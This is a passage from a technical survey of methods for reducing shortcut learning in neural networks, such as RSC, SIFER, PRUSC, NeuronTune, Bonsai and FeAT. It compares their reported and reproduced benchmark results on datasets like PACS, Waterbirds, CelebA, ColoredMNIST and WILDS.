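so the gap shrinks at every step. This assumes that muting always raises the loss and that the learning rate is very small. The derivation also treats $\gamma_t$ as a constant when it differentiates, which amounts to assuming that the muted and unmuted losses pull the weights in the same direction. In the PACS experiment the gap did shrink after the first epoch. A small gap shows that the network no longer depends on its most sensitive units, but it may have spread its reliance over several shortcuts.

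### PACS and the re-runs

RSC with both variants combined raised average PACS accuracy from 79.9% to 85.2% on a ResNet-18. Huang and colleagues also compared RSC with other ways of choosing what to hide.

| What training hides | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.9% |
| Random patches of the picture | 80.6% |
| Random cells and channels | 81.2% |
| Cells and channels with the highest activations | 82.9% |
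| Cells and channels with the largest gradients (RSC) | 85.2% |

The choice of which units to suppress accounts for about four points of the gain of just over five, which is better evidence for targeted masking than MaskTune's comparison with random windows. But the settings that gave 85.2% were the ones that did best in a series of comparisons on PACS, and the same figure appears in both those comparisons and the main results. Huang and colleagues seem to have tuned RSC on the scores they then reported.

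Schmidt ran the official code again, five times for each style. The last two columns show how far the result held up.

| Test style | Baseline | RSC, as reported | RSC, Schmidt's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 96.3% | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| Art | 79.0% | 83.4% | 80.4% |
| Cartoons | 73.9% | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| Sketches | 70.6% | 80.9% | 80.8% |
| Average | 79.9% | 85.2% | 83.1% |

The average gain drops from 5.2 points to 3.2, and most of the remaining gain comes from sketches. Sketches have no colour, so a network that relies on colour should do badly on them. The improvement on sketches is the part of the result that Schmidt reproduced almost exactly.

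Comparing RSC with ERM under the same tuning is a harder test. To do this, Schmidt added RSC to DomainBed, a framework from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that draws every method's settings from fixed ranges. Schmidt used a ResNet-50 and chose settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.

| Dataset | ERM | RSC |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 77.5% | 77.1% |
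| Office-Home (household and office objects) | 66.5% | 65.5% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 46.1% | 46.6% |
| DomainNet (six styles, 345 classes) | 40.9% | 38.9% |
| Average | 63.3% | 62.7% |

Huang and colleagues had reported 87.8% for RSC on PACS with a ResNet-50, against 83.3% for the baseline. In DomainBed, RSC scored nearly three points lower and the baseline about two points higher, which erased RSC's advantage. RSC also trailed ERM on average, with 64.3% against 65.0%, when Schmidt chose the settings by accuracy in the test domain.

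Schmidt was proposing a rival method, and warned that fixed ranges and a constant learning rate may not suit every method equally. In Schmidt's experiments, tuning the learning rate schedule often mattered more than the choice of method. Even so, a gain that disappears when ERM gets equal tuning is weak evidence that muting units makes networks learn better features.

On ordinary ImageNet, RSC raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 77.2%, whereas MaskTune had slightly lowered accuracy. The RSC networks were fine-tuned for 80 epochs and the baselines were standard published models, so the extra training may explain some of RSC's gain.

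### The feature sieve

RSC hides a feature for one step, but the lower layers can keep computing it. In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) tried to erase easy features from the lower layers. Their method, SIFER, is based on the idea that easy features form in a network's early layers, spread upwards, and prevent the later layers from learning harder ones.

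SIFER attaches a small auxiliary classifier to an intermediate layer. In most steps, the main network trains on the labels as usual, and the auxiliary classifier learns to predict the same labels from that layer's activations. The auxiliary classifier sends no gradients back into the main network, so it can use only the features that the lower layers already compute, without training them to compute more.

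Every few dozen batches comes an erasing step. SIFER freezes the auxiliary classifier $\mathcal{A}$ and trains only the layers below it, $\mathcal{M}_d$, to make its output as uninformative as possible. With $n$ classes, the forgetting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathrm{CE}\left(\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{M}_d(x)),\; \left[\tfrac{1}{n}, \dots, \tfrac{1}{n}\right]\right)$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with a uniform distribution in place of the label. With two classes, the loss is about 2.31 when the auxiliary classifier is 99% sure of one class, and reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the classifier gives each class a 50% probability. The lower layers can reach that minimum only by changing the features that the auxiliary classifier uses.

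The auxiliary classifier's output can be uniform even when the feature is still present, because the lower layers may have re-encoded it in a form the classifier cannot detect. One reason to alternate erasure steps with steps that train the classifier is that it can then learn to detect the feature in its new form.

Which features count as simple depends on where the auxiliary classifier is placed. A small classifier after the first stage of the network can predict the label only from features that are nearly complete by then, such as colour. A classifier placed later, or one with more layers, can also use shapes and parts of objects, so SIFER will erase those as well. SIFER therefore needs no definition of a simple feature, but a badly placed classifier could cause it to erase the core feature. Tiwari and Shenoy chose among three positions in a ResNet-18 by validation accuracy. They used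 the first for NICO (animal photographs), the second for CelebA and the third for ImageNet-9 (nine broad ImageNet classes).

### Erasing the digit without learning the photograph

To test whether erasing works, Tiwari and Shenoy used the paired images of Shah and colleagues, in which a zero appears with a car and a one with a truck. They froze a trained network and fitted a linear classifier to each layer's activations to measure how well that layer distinguished the two digits or the two vehicles. In an ordinary network, the early layers carried some information about the vehicle, but the later layers lost it. SIFER reduced information about the digit in the early layers and increased information about the vehicle in the later ones.

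This is direct evidence that the easy feature was limiting how well the network learned the harder one. But the network does not necessarily use every feature that a linear classifier can extract from it. Tiwari and Shenoy also scrambled one feature at a time in the test images, both for these pairs and for a simpler set of red 0s and green 1s. They chose SIFER's settings using validation images in which the easy feature was already random. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

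| Training images | Method | Easy feature scrambled | Hard feature scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | ERM | 57.0% | 92.2% |
| Coloured digits | SIFER | 99.5% | 58.1% |
| Digit with photograph | ERM | 58.1% | 100% |
| Digit with photograph | SIFER | 62.4% | 48.9% |

On the coloured digits, SIFER switched the network almost entirely from colour to shape. On the pairs, it stopped the network from using the digit, since accuracy fell to chance when the photograph was scrambled. But when the digit was scrambled, accuracy was only 62.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, about four points above ERM. The network still learned little from the photograph, although Shah and colleagues had shown that this harder feature was available.

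### SIFER on photographs

Tiwari and Shenoy then tested SIFER on photographs, starting from a ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights. BAR contains pictures of six activities. The training backgrounds always match the activity (rocks for climbing), and the test backgrounds never do (ice for climbing). ImageNet-A contains photographs that ImageNet classifiers get wrong. The third column gives the best result they list from other methods that don't use shortcut labels.

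| Test | ERM | Best other method | SIFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, tuned on test-like images | 51.9% | 69.9% | 72.1% |
| BAR, tuned on training-like images | 35.3% | 64.4% | 65.8% |
| ImageNet-9 | 90.8% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9% | 36.0% | 40.0% |
| CelebA, average over groups | 70.3% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| CelebA, examples that contradict the shortcut | 52.5% | 87.2% | 88.0% |

SIFER's gains over ERM are large, but they may not all come from the sieve. ERM with self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without labels, reached 60.9% on BAR and 34.2% on ImageNet-A, so the starting weights matter a great deal. SIFER has a further advantage on ImageNet-9 because its starting weights came from ImageNet, the source of that dataset's photographs. SIFER leads the best alternatives by 0.1 to 4 points.

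CelebA is the most interesting case because Alavi's edits had failed there. In an ordinary network, a linear classifier could predict gender from the activations more easily than hair colour. With SIFER, hair colour became easier to predict than gender, particularly in the upper layers. Accuracy on examples that contradict the shortcut rose by 35 points and slightly exceeded the 87.5% reached by the best method that used gender labels in training. However, Tiwari and Shenoy chose SIFER's settings by accuracy averaged over groups, which requires gender labels on the validation images.

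### Pruning the shortcut out of a trained network

Both methods so far need control over training. *PRUSC*, introduced in *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024), starts from a network that has finished ordinary training and deletes about half of its weights. The goal is a smaller network that does not depend on the shortcut.

Le and colleagues find signs of the shortcut by clustering. In the last hidden layer of a CelebA hair-colour classifier, pictures with the same gender, age or beard lie close together, although the network was trained without labels for these attributes. When they sorted the training pictures into eight clusters, 97.3% matched the most common gender in their cluster and 97.0% matched the most common hair colour. A cluster therefore roughly corresponds to a value of the shortcut, even if nobody has identified what the shortcut is.

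A picture probably contradicts the shortcut if its class differs from that of nearly every other picture in its cluster. An example is a blond man in a cluster of dark-haired men. PRUSC collects all such pictures and adds others drawn evenly from the suitable clusters. The resulting subset contains about a tenth of the training data, with the same number of pictures in each class.

It then freezes the weights and learns a mask over them. Each weight $w_i$ has a score $\pi_i$, and training adds random noise to the score and rounds the result to keep or delete. The loss is

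$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha \sum_i \pi_i + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}$$

The first term preserves accuracy on the labels and the second encourages deletion. The third, a contrastive loss, breaks up the clusters. For a picture with activations $r$ in the last hidden layer, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}} = -\sum_{i} \log \frac{\exp(r \cdot r_i^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{p} \exp(r \cdot r_p^{+}/\tau) + \sum_{n} \exp(r \cdot r_n^{-}/\tau)}$$

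where $\tau$ is a constant. The $r^+$ belong to pictures of the same class in other clusters, and the loss pulls them closer. The $r^-$ belong to pictures in the same cluster, whatever their class, and the loss pushes them away. A blond woman's picture therefore moves away from other pictures in her cluster, most of them also of blond women, and towards blond people in other clusters. Weights that mainly keep the old clusters together become candidates for deletion. Finally, PRUSC fine-tunes the remaining network on the same subset for a few epochs.

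On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7% to 89.7%. The middle column below shows the results when Le and colleagues used the same subset only to refit the last layer, without pruning.

| Dataset | ERM | Last layer refitted | PRUSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 49.7% | 67.7% | 89.7% |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 34.4% | 48.8% | 75.1% |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 75.5% | 82.5% |

In the ISIC training data, nearly half of the benign pictures show coloured patches stuck to the skin, but no malignant pictures do. Le and colleagues digitally added patches to malignant pictures to test this missing combination. PRUSC more than doubled accuracy on these pictures without training on any like them. It did less well on Waterbirds, whose training set has few pictures of waterbirds on land from which to build a balanced subset.

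It is less clear which part of the procedure is responsible for its results. Le and colleagues removed one component at a time on CelebA with a ResNet-18, where ERM reached 48.5%.

| Procedure | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prune with the contrastive loss, then fine-tune | 89.6% |
| Prune without the contrastive loss, then fine-tune | 41.8% |
| Prune with the contrastive loss, no fine-tuning | 43.7% |
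| Fine-tune the whole network, no pruning | 78.9% |
| Refit only the last layer, no pruning | 79.5% |

Pruning alone did not help. Refitting the last layer on the balanced subset gave 31 points of the 41-point gain, so most of the benefit for this network came from the choice of examples, and pruning added the other ten points. Oddly, fine-tuning on the same subset helped the full network a lot but did not help a network pruned without the contrastive loss.

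Le and colleagues' results support the claim that deleting the right weights makes it easier to retrain a network away from the shortcut. This is weaker than their conclusion that a trained network contains a smaller one that uses only the core features. With the smaller network, worst-group accuracy rose for five of the six attributes they tested, but it fell from 88.2% to 82.0% when groups were defined by hair colour and age.

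### Suppressing neurons that go with errors

*NeuronTune* also works on a finished network, but it uses the network's mistakes to choose what to suppress. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, look at each neuron in the last hidden layer and compare its typical activation on the examples of a class that the network gets wrong with its typical activation on those it gets right:

$$\delta_i^y = \mathrm{Med}(\text{activations of neuron } i \text{ on misclassified examples of class } y) - \mathrm{Med}(\text{the same on correct ones})$$

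If the difference is positive, the neuron is more active when the network fails, so NeuronTune sets it to zero. NeuronTune then retrains the last layer with the rest of the network frozen. The following invented medians are for the class "waterbird".

| Neuron responds to | Wrong | Right | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 2.0 | 0.3 | +1.7 | Suppress |
| Webbed feet | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.5 | Keep |
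| Water | 0.2 | 1.8 | −1.6 | Keep |

The forest neuron stands out because most misclassified waterbirds are on land. The water neuron carries the same shortcut but looks helpful for waterbirds. It stands out only in the comparison for landbirds, because most misclassified landbirds are on water.

NeuronTune needs enough labelled errors to compare, and errors can have causes other than shortcuts. If some waterbirds have short beaks like landbirds, a neuron for short beaks will also be more active on mistakes, so NeuronTune may suppress a core feature.

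Zheng and colleagues justify the rule with a two-layer linear model. Each input has a core part that determines the label, up to some noise, and a shortcut part that usually agrees with the label but sometimes conflicts with it. In this model, $\delta_i^y$ is positive for roughly those neurons whose weights on the shortcut point the wrong way. They also prove that if every neuron responds about equally to the core feature and the shortcut, suppressing these neurons and retraining the last layer brings the model closer to an unbiased one.

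The proof also shows that the shortcut's total weight in the decision does not change, while the weight on the core feature moves closer to its ideal value. The model therefore improves by relying more on the core feature, which is also the aim of MaskTune. Zheng and colleagues expect a small loss of average accuracy, for instance on waterbirds that appear on water. They report improvements on image and text datasets.

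### What units can reach and pixels cannot

The coloured digits are the clearest case for working inside the network. The colour fills the digit, so a mask over it would also hide the shape. SIFER reached 99.5% by removing the colour and keeping the shape. The same should hold for a faint tint over a whole photograph. Working inside the network also helps with text, because a neuron can respond to every mention of a film director, and a method that suppresses that neuron does not have to find each name.

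This works only if the network keeps the two features in separate units. Often it does not, which is why Zheng and colleagues do not try to sort neurons into core and shortcut. It is also uncertain whether RSC's success on sketches came from muting the channels that carry colour. The spatial variant, which mutes every channel in a cell, raised accuracy on sketches from 70.6% to 79.6%, and adding the channel variant raised it only to 80.9%.

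The digit and photograph pairs are better suited to masking pixels, because the two features sit in different parts of the image. A mask over the digit removes it completely, so no later layer can recover it. Inside the network, many units may hold the same information. If one cell of the last grid is muted, its neighbours may still carry that information, because each also draws on a large area of the image. Masking the input also forces every layer to work without the masked feature, whereas a method that retrains only the last layer, such as NeuronTune, cannot create a feature that the network never learned.

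Masks on pixels are also easier to check than deleted weights. Lee and colleagues could show people a heat map and ask whether it covered the object, but people can't inspect millions of deleted weights that way. To find out what their pruned network had stopped using, Le and colleagues had to choose six facial attributes and measure the network's accuracy with labels for each.

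## Discovering new features in rounds while keeping the old ones

Masking, muting and pruning push a network towards other features by removing the ones it uses, so the network can lose a feature it needs. Another family of methods keeps the old features and adds new ones, trained on the training examples where the old features perform poorly.

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) introduced one such method, nicknamed Bonsai, in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*. Its discovery phase trains several networks in turn, each on a problem that the earlier networks' features cannot solve. Its synthesis phase then merges these networks into one.

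### How Bonsai discovers features

Let $\Phi_k(x)$ be the list of features found so far, and divide the training data into subsets. Write $C_i(\Phi_k, w)$ for the average loss on subset $i$ when a linear classifier with weights $w$ uses those features. Bonsai looks for the mixture of subsets on which the old features do worst:

$$R = \max_{\lambda} \min_{w} \sum_i \lambda_i \, C_i(\Phi_k, w)$$

The mixture weights $\lambda_i$ are never negative and add up to 1. A new network then trains on this mixture and learns its own features. If its loss falls below $R$, it has learned something useful that the old features lacked.

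ColoredMNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, shows why this works. The task is to separate 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time. The training data come from two *environments*, parts of a dataset collected under different conditions. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test set.

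A first network that relies on colour is right on about 85% of the training images. Colour matches the label in all of those images and in none of the rest. If the two subsets are weighted equally, colour is no better than guessing, while shape still predicts the label 75% of the time in both. Training a network on this mixture therefore favours learning shape.

Solving for the mixture in every round would require merging the features each time. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with von Neumann's minimax theorem, which allows them to swap the maximum and minimum because the loss is convex in $w$:

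$$R = \min_w \max_i \, C_i(\Phi_k, w)$$

A new network can therefore simply minimise its loss on whichever subset is currently worst. Group DRO has the same objective, but takes its subsets from group labels, whereas Bonsai takes them from earlier networks' mistakes:

1. Train a network by ERM on all the training data.
2. Split the data into the examples it gets right and the examples it gets wrong.
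3. Train a new network from random weights to minimise the largest average loss over all subsets so far.
4. Split the data again by the new network's mistakes, add both parts to the collection, and repeat step 3 for a chosen number of rounds.

Each network stops training when validation data show overfitting because, as with Just Train Twice, a network that memorised the exceptions would leave no errors to learn from.

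### Merging the networks into a starting point

In the synthesis phase, every discovered network labels every training image. One new network, with a shared body and a separate linear output layer for each old network, learns to reproduce all these labels. The output layers have to be linear because a more powerful one could compute the labels from the raw image, and the body could then pass the image through unchanged. The loss gives the images that every network classified correctly the same total weight as the remaining images, so that these easy images don't dominate training just because they are the majority.

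The merged network contains several features but does not indicate which to trust. Zhang and colleagues use it as a starting point for methods that select which features to use. Many of these methods compare environments. IRMv1, for example, searches for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment, and vREx penalises differences in loss between environments.

Such methods are hard to train. On ColoredMNIST, all nine methods that Zhang and colleagues tried, including RSC, failed when trained from random weights. When they started six of the methods from a network that had learned only shape, training pulled the network back towards colour. The penalties were too strong for a network to learn features from scratch, but they still didn't stop a trained one from returning to the colour shortcut. A frozen Bonsai body helps with both problems, because the method applied afterwards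 only has to choose among existing features.

The table gives test accuracy on ColoredMNIST. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling to counter gradient starvation. It penalises large network outputs and needs no environment labels.

| Final training | Environment labels | Random start | ERM start | Frozen Bonsai features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | Yes | 54.0% | 68.9% | 69.9% |
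| vREx | Yes | 53.1% | 69.3% | 69.9% |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 49.8% | 65.5% | 70.4% |
| ERM | No | 27.3% | 27.3% | 35.6% |

With Bonsai features, three of the four methods came close to the best possible result, the 72.1% reached by a network trained without colour. The exception was ERM, which still relied mostly on colour and scored below chance, even though shape was available in the frozen body. Keeping every feature also keeps the shortcut, so something else has to stop the model from relying on it.

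Spectral decoupling did this without environment labels, but Zhang and colleagues chose every method's settings by test accuracy. They point out that this favours starting with ERM, where results depend heavily on how long ERM runs.

They also tested a reversed task, in which shape predicted the label better than colour. Predict then Interpolate (PI), a method that looks for the second-easiest feature, fell from 70.9% on the original task to 51.0% on the reversed one, while vREx on frozen Bonsai features rose from 69.9% to 84.0%. Masking could fail in the same way as PI when the dominant feature is the core feature.

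### Tissue images from a new hospital

Camelyon17 is a more realistic test. It belongs to WILDS, a collection of datasets in which training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. The task is to detect tumours in images of lymph-node tissue, with training images from three hospitals and test images from another.

With settings chosen on held-out images from the training hospitals, ERM reached 66.6% on the new hospital, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points across runs. An ERM classifier on frozen features from two Bonsai rounds reached 78.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Neither result used environment labels, and adding them through IRMv1 or vREx did not improve the Bonsai result. This is the strongest evidence that Bonsai can help without any information about groups.

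The two networks from the discovery phase scored 66.6% and 73.2%, both lower than the merged features. A third round found weaker features, which scored 61.8%, and merging them in lowered the final result to 72.9%. The number of rounds therefore matters a great deal, but Bonsai has no rule for choosing it.

### FeAT: new and old features in one network

*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) criticises Bonsai for this and for restarting the network every round. Its method, Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), keeps training one network body $\varphi$ and gives it a new linear classifier $w_k$ in each round $k$.

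After each round, FeAT splits the training data by whether the current classifier is right. The examples it gets wrong form an augmentation set $D^a_k$, from which the next round should learn new features. The examples it gets right form a retention set $D^r_k$, which protects the old ones. The loss in round $k$ is

$$\max_{0 \le i < k} L_{D^a_i}(w_k \circ \varphi) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{1 \le i < k} L_{D^r_i}(w_i \circ \varphi)$$

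where $L_D$ is the average loss on set $D$, and $D^a_0$ is the whole training set. The first term trains the new classifier on whichever augmentation set it handles worst. The second checks that each earlier classifier still works on the examples it used to get right. If the body loses a feature that an old classifier needs, this term rises.

Suppose shape gives the right label for all ten training images, and colour for only eight. Round 1 is ordinary ERM, and the network learns colour, so the two images that colour mislabels form the augmentation set and the other eight form the retention set. The table compares four possible outcomes of round 2, with $\lambda = 1$. A confident right answer has a loss of 0.1, a confident wrong answer 2.3, and an even guess 0.7.

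| Outcome of round 2 | New classifier, all ten | New classifier, the two | Old classifier, the eight | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still uses colour | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Uses colour in reverse | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Learns shape, loses colour | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Learns shape, keeps colour | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The total loss is the third loss plus the larger of the first two. Learning shape while keeping colour has the lowest total, as intended. But on ColoredMNIST Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, which in this example would shrink the advantage of keeping colour from 0.6 to 0.006.

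The experiments also use a lighter version of FeAT that stores only the sets from the latest round. In the example, the first term then covers only the two images for which colour predicts the wrong label, so using colour in reverse gives a loss of 0.2, the same as the best outcome.

### When to stop

The full version of FeAT stops when a new round's training accuracy falls below a threshold, which suggests that no predictive features are left. It then averages the classifiers from the earlier rounds. For the lighter version on ColoredMNIST, Chen and colleagues add a round's training accuracy to its accuracy on the retention set, and discard the round if the sum is below 130%. They used two variants of ColoredMNIST, one with colour as the more reliable feature and one with shape.

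| More reliable feature | Round | Training | Retention | Sum | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 85.1% | – | – | 11.1% |
| Colour | 2 | 71.9% | 88.1% | 160.0% | 70.6% |
| Colour | 3 | 84.9% | 43.8% | 128.8% | 10.1% |
| Shape | 1 | 88.6% | – | – | 73.5% |
| Shape | 2 | 74.3% | 85.9% | 160.2% | 17.3% |
| Shape | 3 | 86.1% | 48.1% | 134.1% | 85.4% |
| Shape | 4 | 77.3% | 29.1% | 106.4% | 12.5% |

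In the first version, round 2 learned shape. A network using colour in reverse would have scored about 90% on the test set and about 15% in training.

Test accuracy rises and falls from round to round, which suggests that the network alternates between shape and colour instead of keeping both. This is probably because the lighter version discards its earlier augmentation sets. Once the network uses shape, the images it misclassifies become the new augmentation set, and colour helps with most of them. Repeated masking failed in a similar way when each round discarded the earlier masks.

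The rule stopped both runs after a good round, but by a narrow margin. Its 130% threshold lies between a round it had to reject, at 128.8%, and one it had to accept, at 134.1%. On WILDS, Chen and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance.

### Which features ERM learns, and how fast

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about why ERM might leave the core feature weak. In their model, each input contains a core feature that disagrees with the label with probability $\alpha$, a shortcut that disagrees with probability $\beta_e$ in environment $e$, and noise. A two-layer convolutional network with linear activations trains on two environments by gradient descent. All the probabilities are below one half, and the shortcut is more reliable on average:

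$$\alpha > \frac{\beta_1 + \beta_2}{2}$$

According to the theorem, if there is enough data and the initial weights are small, the network very probably learns both features, and the shortcut gains more weight than the core feature at every step.

At the first step, all margins are near zero, so every example affects the weights equally. Examples in which a feature agrees with the label raise that feature's weight, and the others lower it, so the weight grows in proportion to $1 - 2\alpha$ for the core feature and $1 - 2\beta_e$ for the shortcut. On ColoredMNIST, these values are 0.5 for shape, the core feature, and 0.7 on average for colour, the shortcut. By Alavi's salience formula, shape would end up at about 1.1 and colour at about 1.7. The network has learned shape, but its prediction matches colour whenever the two disagree.

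In the same model, IRMv1 with a heavy penalty and no earlier training learns neither feature. If ERM has already learned both features well, the next IRMv1 step strengthens the core feature and weakens the shortcut. But if ERM has barely learned the core feature, that step weakens it further. These results support learning a rich set of features before applying IRMv1.

The theorem covers only how reliable the features are, so it does not account for simplicity bias. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that how hard a feature is to learn also matters.

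### FeAT on ColoredMNIST and WILDS

On ColoredMNIST, Chen and colleagues froze each set of features and trained a final classifier on them with various methods. These are the results for vREx, which uses environment labels, and ERM, which does not.

| More reliable feature | Final training | ERM features | Bonsai | FeAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | vREx | 66.0% | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| Colour | ERM | 12.4% | 11.2% | 17.3% |
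| Shape | vREx | 81.2% | 82.6% | 84.7% |
| Shape | ERM | 73.8% | 71.0% | 76.1% |

FeAT's lead over Bonsai was small when colour was the more reliable feature, and FeAT did not lead with every final method. ERM again relied on the shortcut when that was the more reliable feature.

The next table covers six WILDS datasets, with ERM as the final training method throughout.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | Bonsai | FeAT |
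|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (accuracy at a new hospital) | 74.3% | 74.0% | 77.8% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments (worst-group accuracy) | 55.5% | 63.3% | 68.1% |
| FMoW, satellite images (accuracy in the worst region) | 33.6% | 31.9% | 33.1% |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras (F1 score averaged over species) | 28.2 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Amazon, product reviews (accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer) | 51.1% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
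| RxRx1, cell images (accuracy on new experiments) | 30.2% | 24.2% | 30.7% |

FeAT made a large difference only on CivilComments, where it raised worst-group accuracy by 12.6 points. Its advantage over ERM features there shrank to 1.8 points (71.3% against 69.5%) when Chen and colleagues used Group DRO, which needs group labels, for the final training. FeAT therefore gave much of the benefit of group labels on this dataset, but added little once they were available. Even the runs with ERM used outside information, because Chen and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and the final model using validation data from outside the training distribution.

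They also refitted the last layer by deep feature reweighting, to compare the features themselves. ERM and FeAT features both gave 77.3% on CivilComments, and FeAT led by at most 1.6 points on four other datasets. ERM's features were almost as useful when the last layer was refitted on suitable examples, so much of the gain on CivilComments may come from how the final classifier weighs the features.

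Bonsai's gain on Camelyon17 disappeared in this comparison. Part of the reason may be whether the features were frozen. Using the fifth hospital's images to choose settings, Zhang and colleagues reached 78.6% with frozen features and 74.7% when they let the features change, and the 74.7% is close to the new result. The ERM baseline in this comparison was also about four points higher than theirs. FeAT trains much faster than Bonsai on Camelyon17, taking 101 minutes compared with 215, while ERM takes 56.

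### When the shortcut never fails

If colour gave the right label for all ten images in the example, the first network would make no mistakes, and neither method would have anything to train new features on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no further rounds are needed in this case, because the first network's features already work perfectly in every training environment. But if every cow in every training environment stands on grass, the network can label all the training images correctly and still mislabel a cow on a beach.

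More data of the same kind would not be enough. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies a related problem in methods that compare environments. It found that when the environments did not differ in an informative way, worst-group accuracy stayed low and additional samples could not fully make up for the missing variation.

Masking does not depend on the network making mistakes, because it can hide the grass even when the grass predicts the label correctly every time. The network may still learn little about the harder feature, as happened with SIFER on the pairs of digits and photographs.

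Masking can hide the core feature. Bonsai and FeAT avoid this because they train on complete images and are designed to preserve the first feature. However, if many labels are wrong, the misclassified examples will include many mislabelled images, and training hard on these could make the network memorise noise.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) looks for the exceptions after training has finished, when the network may no longer make any mistakes on them. It identifies them by how the trained network responds to perturbations, and it requires no group labels at any stage and no choice of early stopping point. Rebalancing the training data with these examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. The method still requires the training data to contain such examples.

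### Variety without examples that break the shortcut

A simpler way to collect features is to train the same network several times from different random seeds and join the features from each run. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, tested this on ImageNet by fitting linear classifiers for new tasks on top of the learned features. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the joined features of four separately trained ResNet-50s gave 46.6% accuracy. A network of the same size, made of four ResNet-50s trained together, gave 41.9%.

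Their explanation is that nothing in a single training run favors keeping a feature if others already carry the same information about the training labels. Weight decay makes this worse. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it raised a network's accuracy from 91.4% to 94.9%. But when they reused the features for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy was 29.2% with weight decay and 49.7% without it. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that stronger weight decay during synthesis in Bonsai made the merged features less reliable.

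However, different seeds are unlikely to help against a strong shortcut, because every run may learn it. Shah and colleagues found this with ensembles.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tries to force the runs apart without relying on mistakes. Yunis objects that methods which give misclassified examples extra weight ignore what the network could still learn from the examples it gets right. The alternative assumes that a network's main features lie in the strongest directions of its weight matrices. After each round, Yunis finds the top three input directions of every weight matrix by singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. The next network starts afresh and may not use them. If the columns of $V$ hold all the directions collected so far, the gradient for a weight matrix $W$ becomes

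$$\nabla W' = \nabla W\,(I - VV^\top)$$

which removes any part of the update that lies along those directions. The same projection applies to the weights.

Yunis tested this on the pairs of digits and photographs with a small four-layer network. At first, replacing the photograph with one from the other class caused almost no errors, but in later rounds it caused errors on more than 60% of images. The later networks relied on the photographs, even though no training example contradicted the digit. Their overall validation error also rose, because the photographs are harder to classify.

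The evidence that these networks contained more information about the photographs is weaker. A linear classifier on the middle layers told cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for five early networks and 69.3% for five late ones. The late result had a standard deviation of 3.9 points.

On larger image networks, joining the networks from several rounds worked no better than joining networks trained from different random seeds. Yunis did improve on random seeds there by penalising similarity between the networks' internal representations. For language models, neither this penalty nor the other ways of encouraging variety that Yunis tried beat ordinary ensembles.

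## Are the other features missing, or learned but unused?

Masking, Bonsai and FeAT all try to change what a network learns. That effort is unnecessary if ordinary training already produces the core feature and the network merely gives it too little weight. Write $h(x)$ for the activations of the last hidden layer, so that the class score is a weighted sum $w \cdot h(x)$. A network that mislabels waterbirds on land may then have either of two faults:

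- The core feature is *missing*. No choice of $w$ gives good accuracy in every group, because $h(x)$ carries too little usable information about the bird.
- The core feature is *unused*. A suitable $w$ exists, but ERM settled on one that favours the background.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which refits only $w$, can repair the second fault. The first requires changes to the layers below.

### Evidence that the feature is already there

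Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks by ERM on versions of Waterbirds that varied in the share of birds shown on matching backgrounds. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Matching backgrounds in training | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
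| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last network was trained without any birds on the wrong background, yet it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the first network did. In a network trained on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for its bird and its background, much as in Alavi's additive rule. A grey background removes the background's contribution, so the bird determines the prediction.

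Refitting the last layer on a group-balanced part of the validation data also raised worst-group accuracy, from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The lower layers stayed frozen, so the refitted classifiers used only features those layers already computed.

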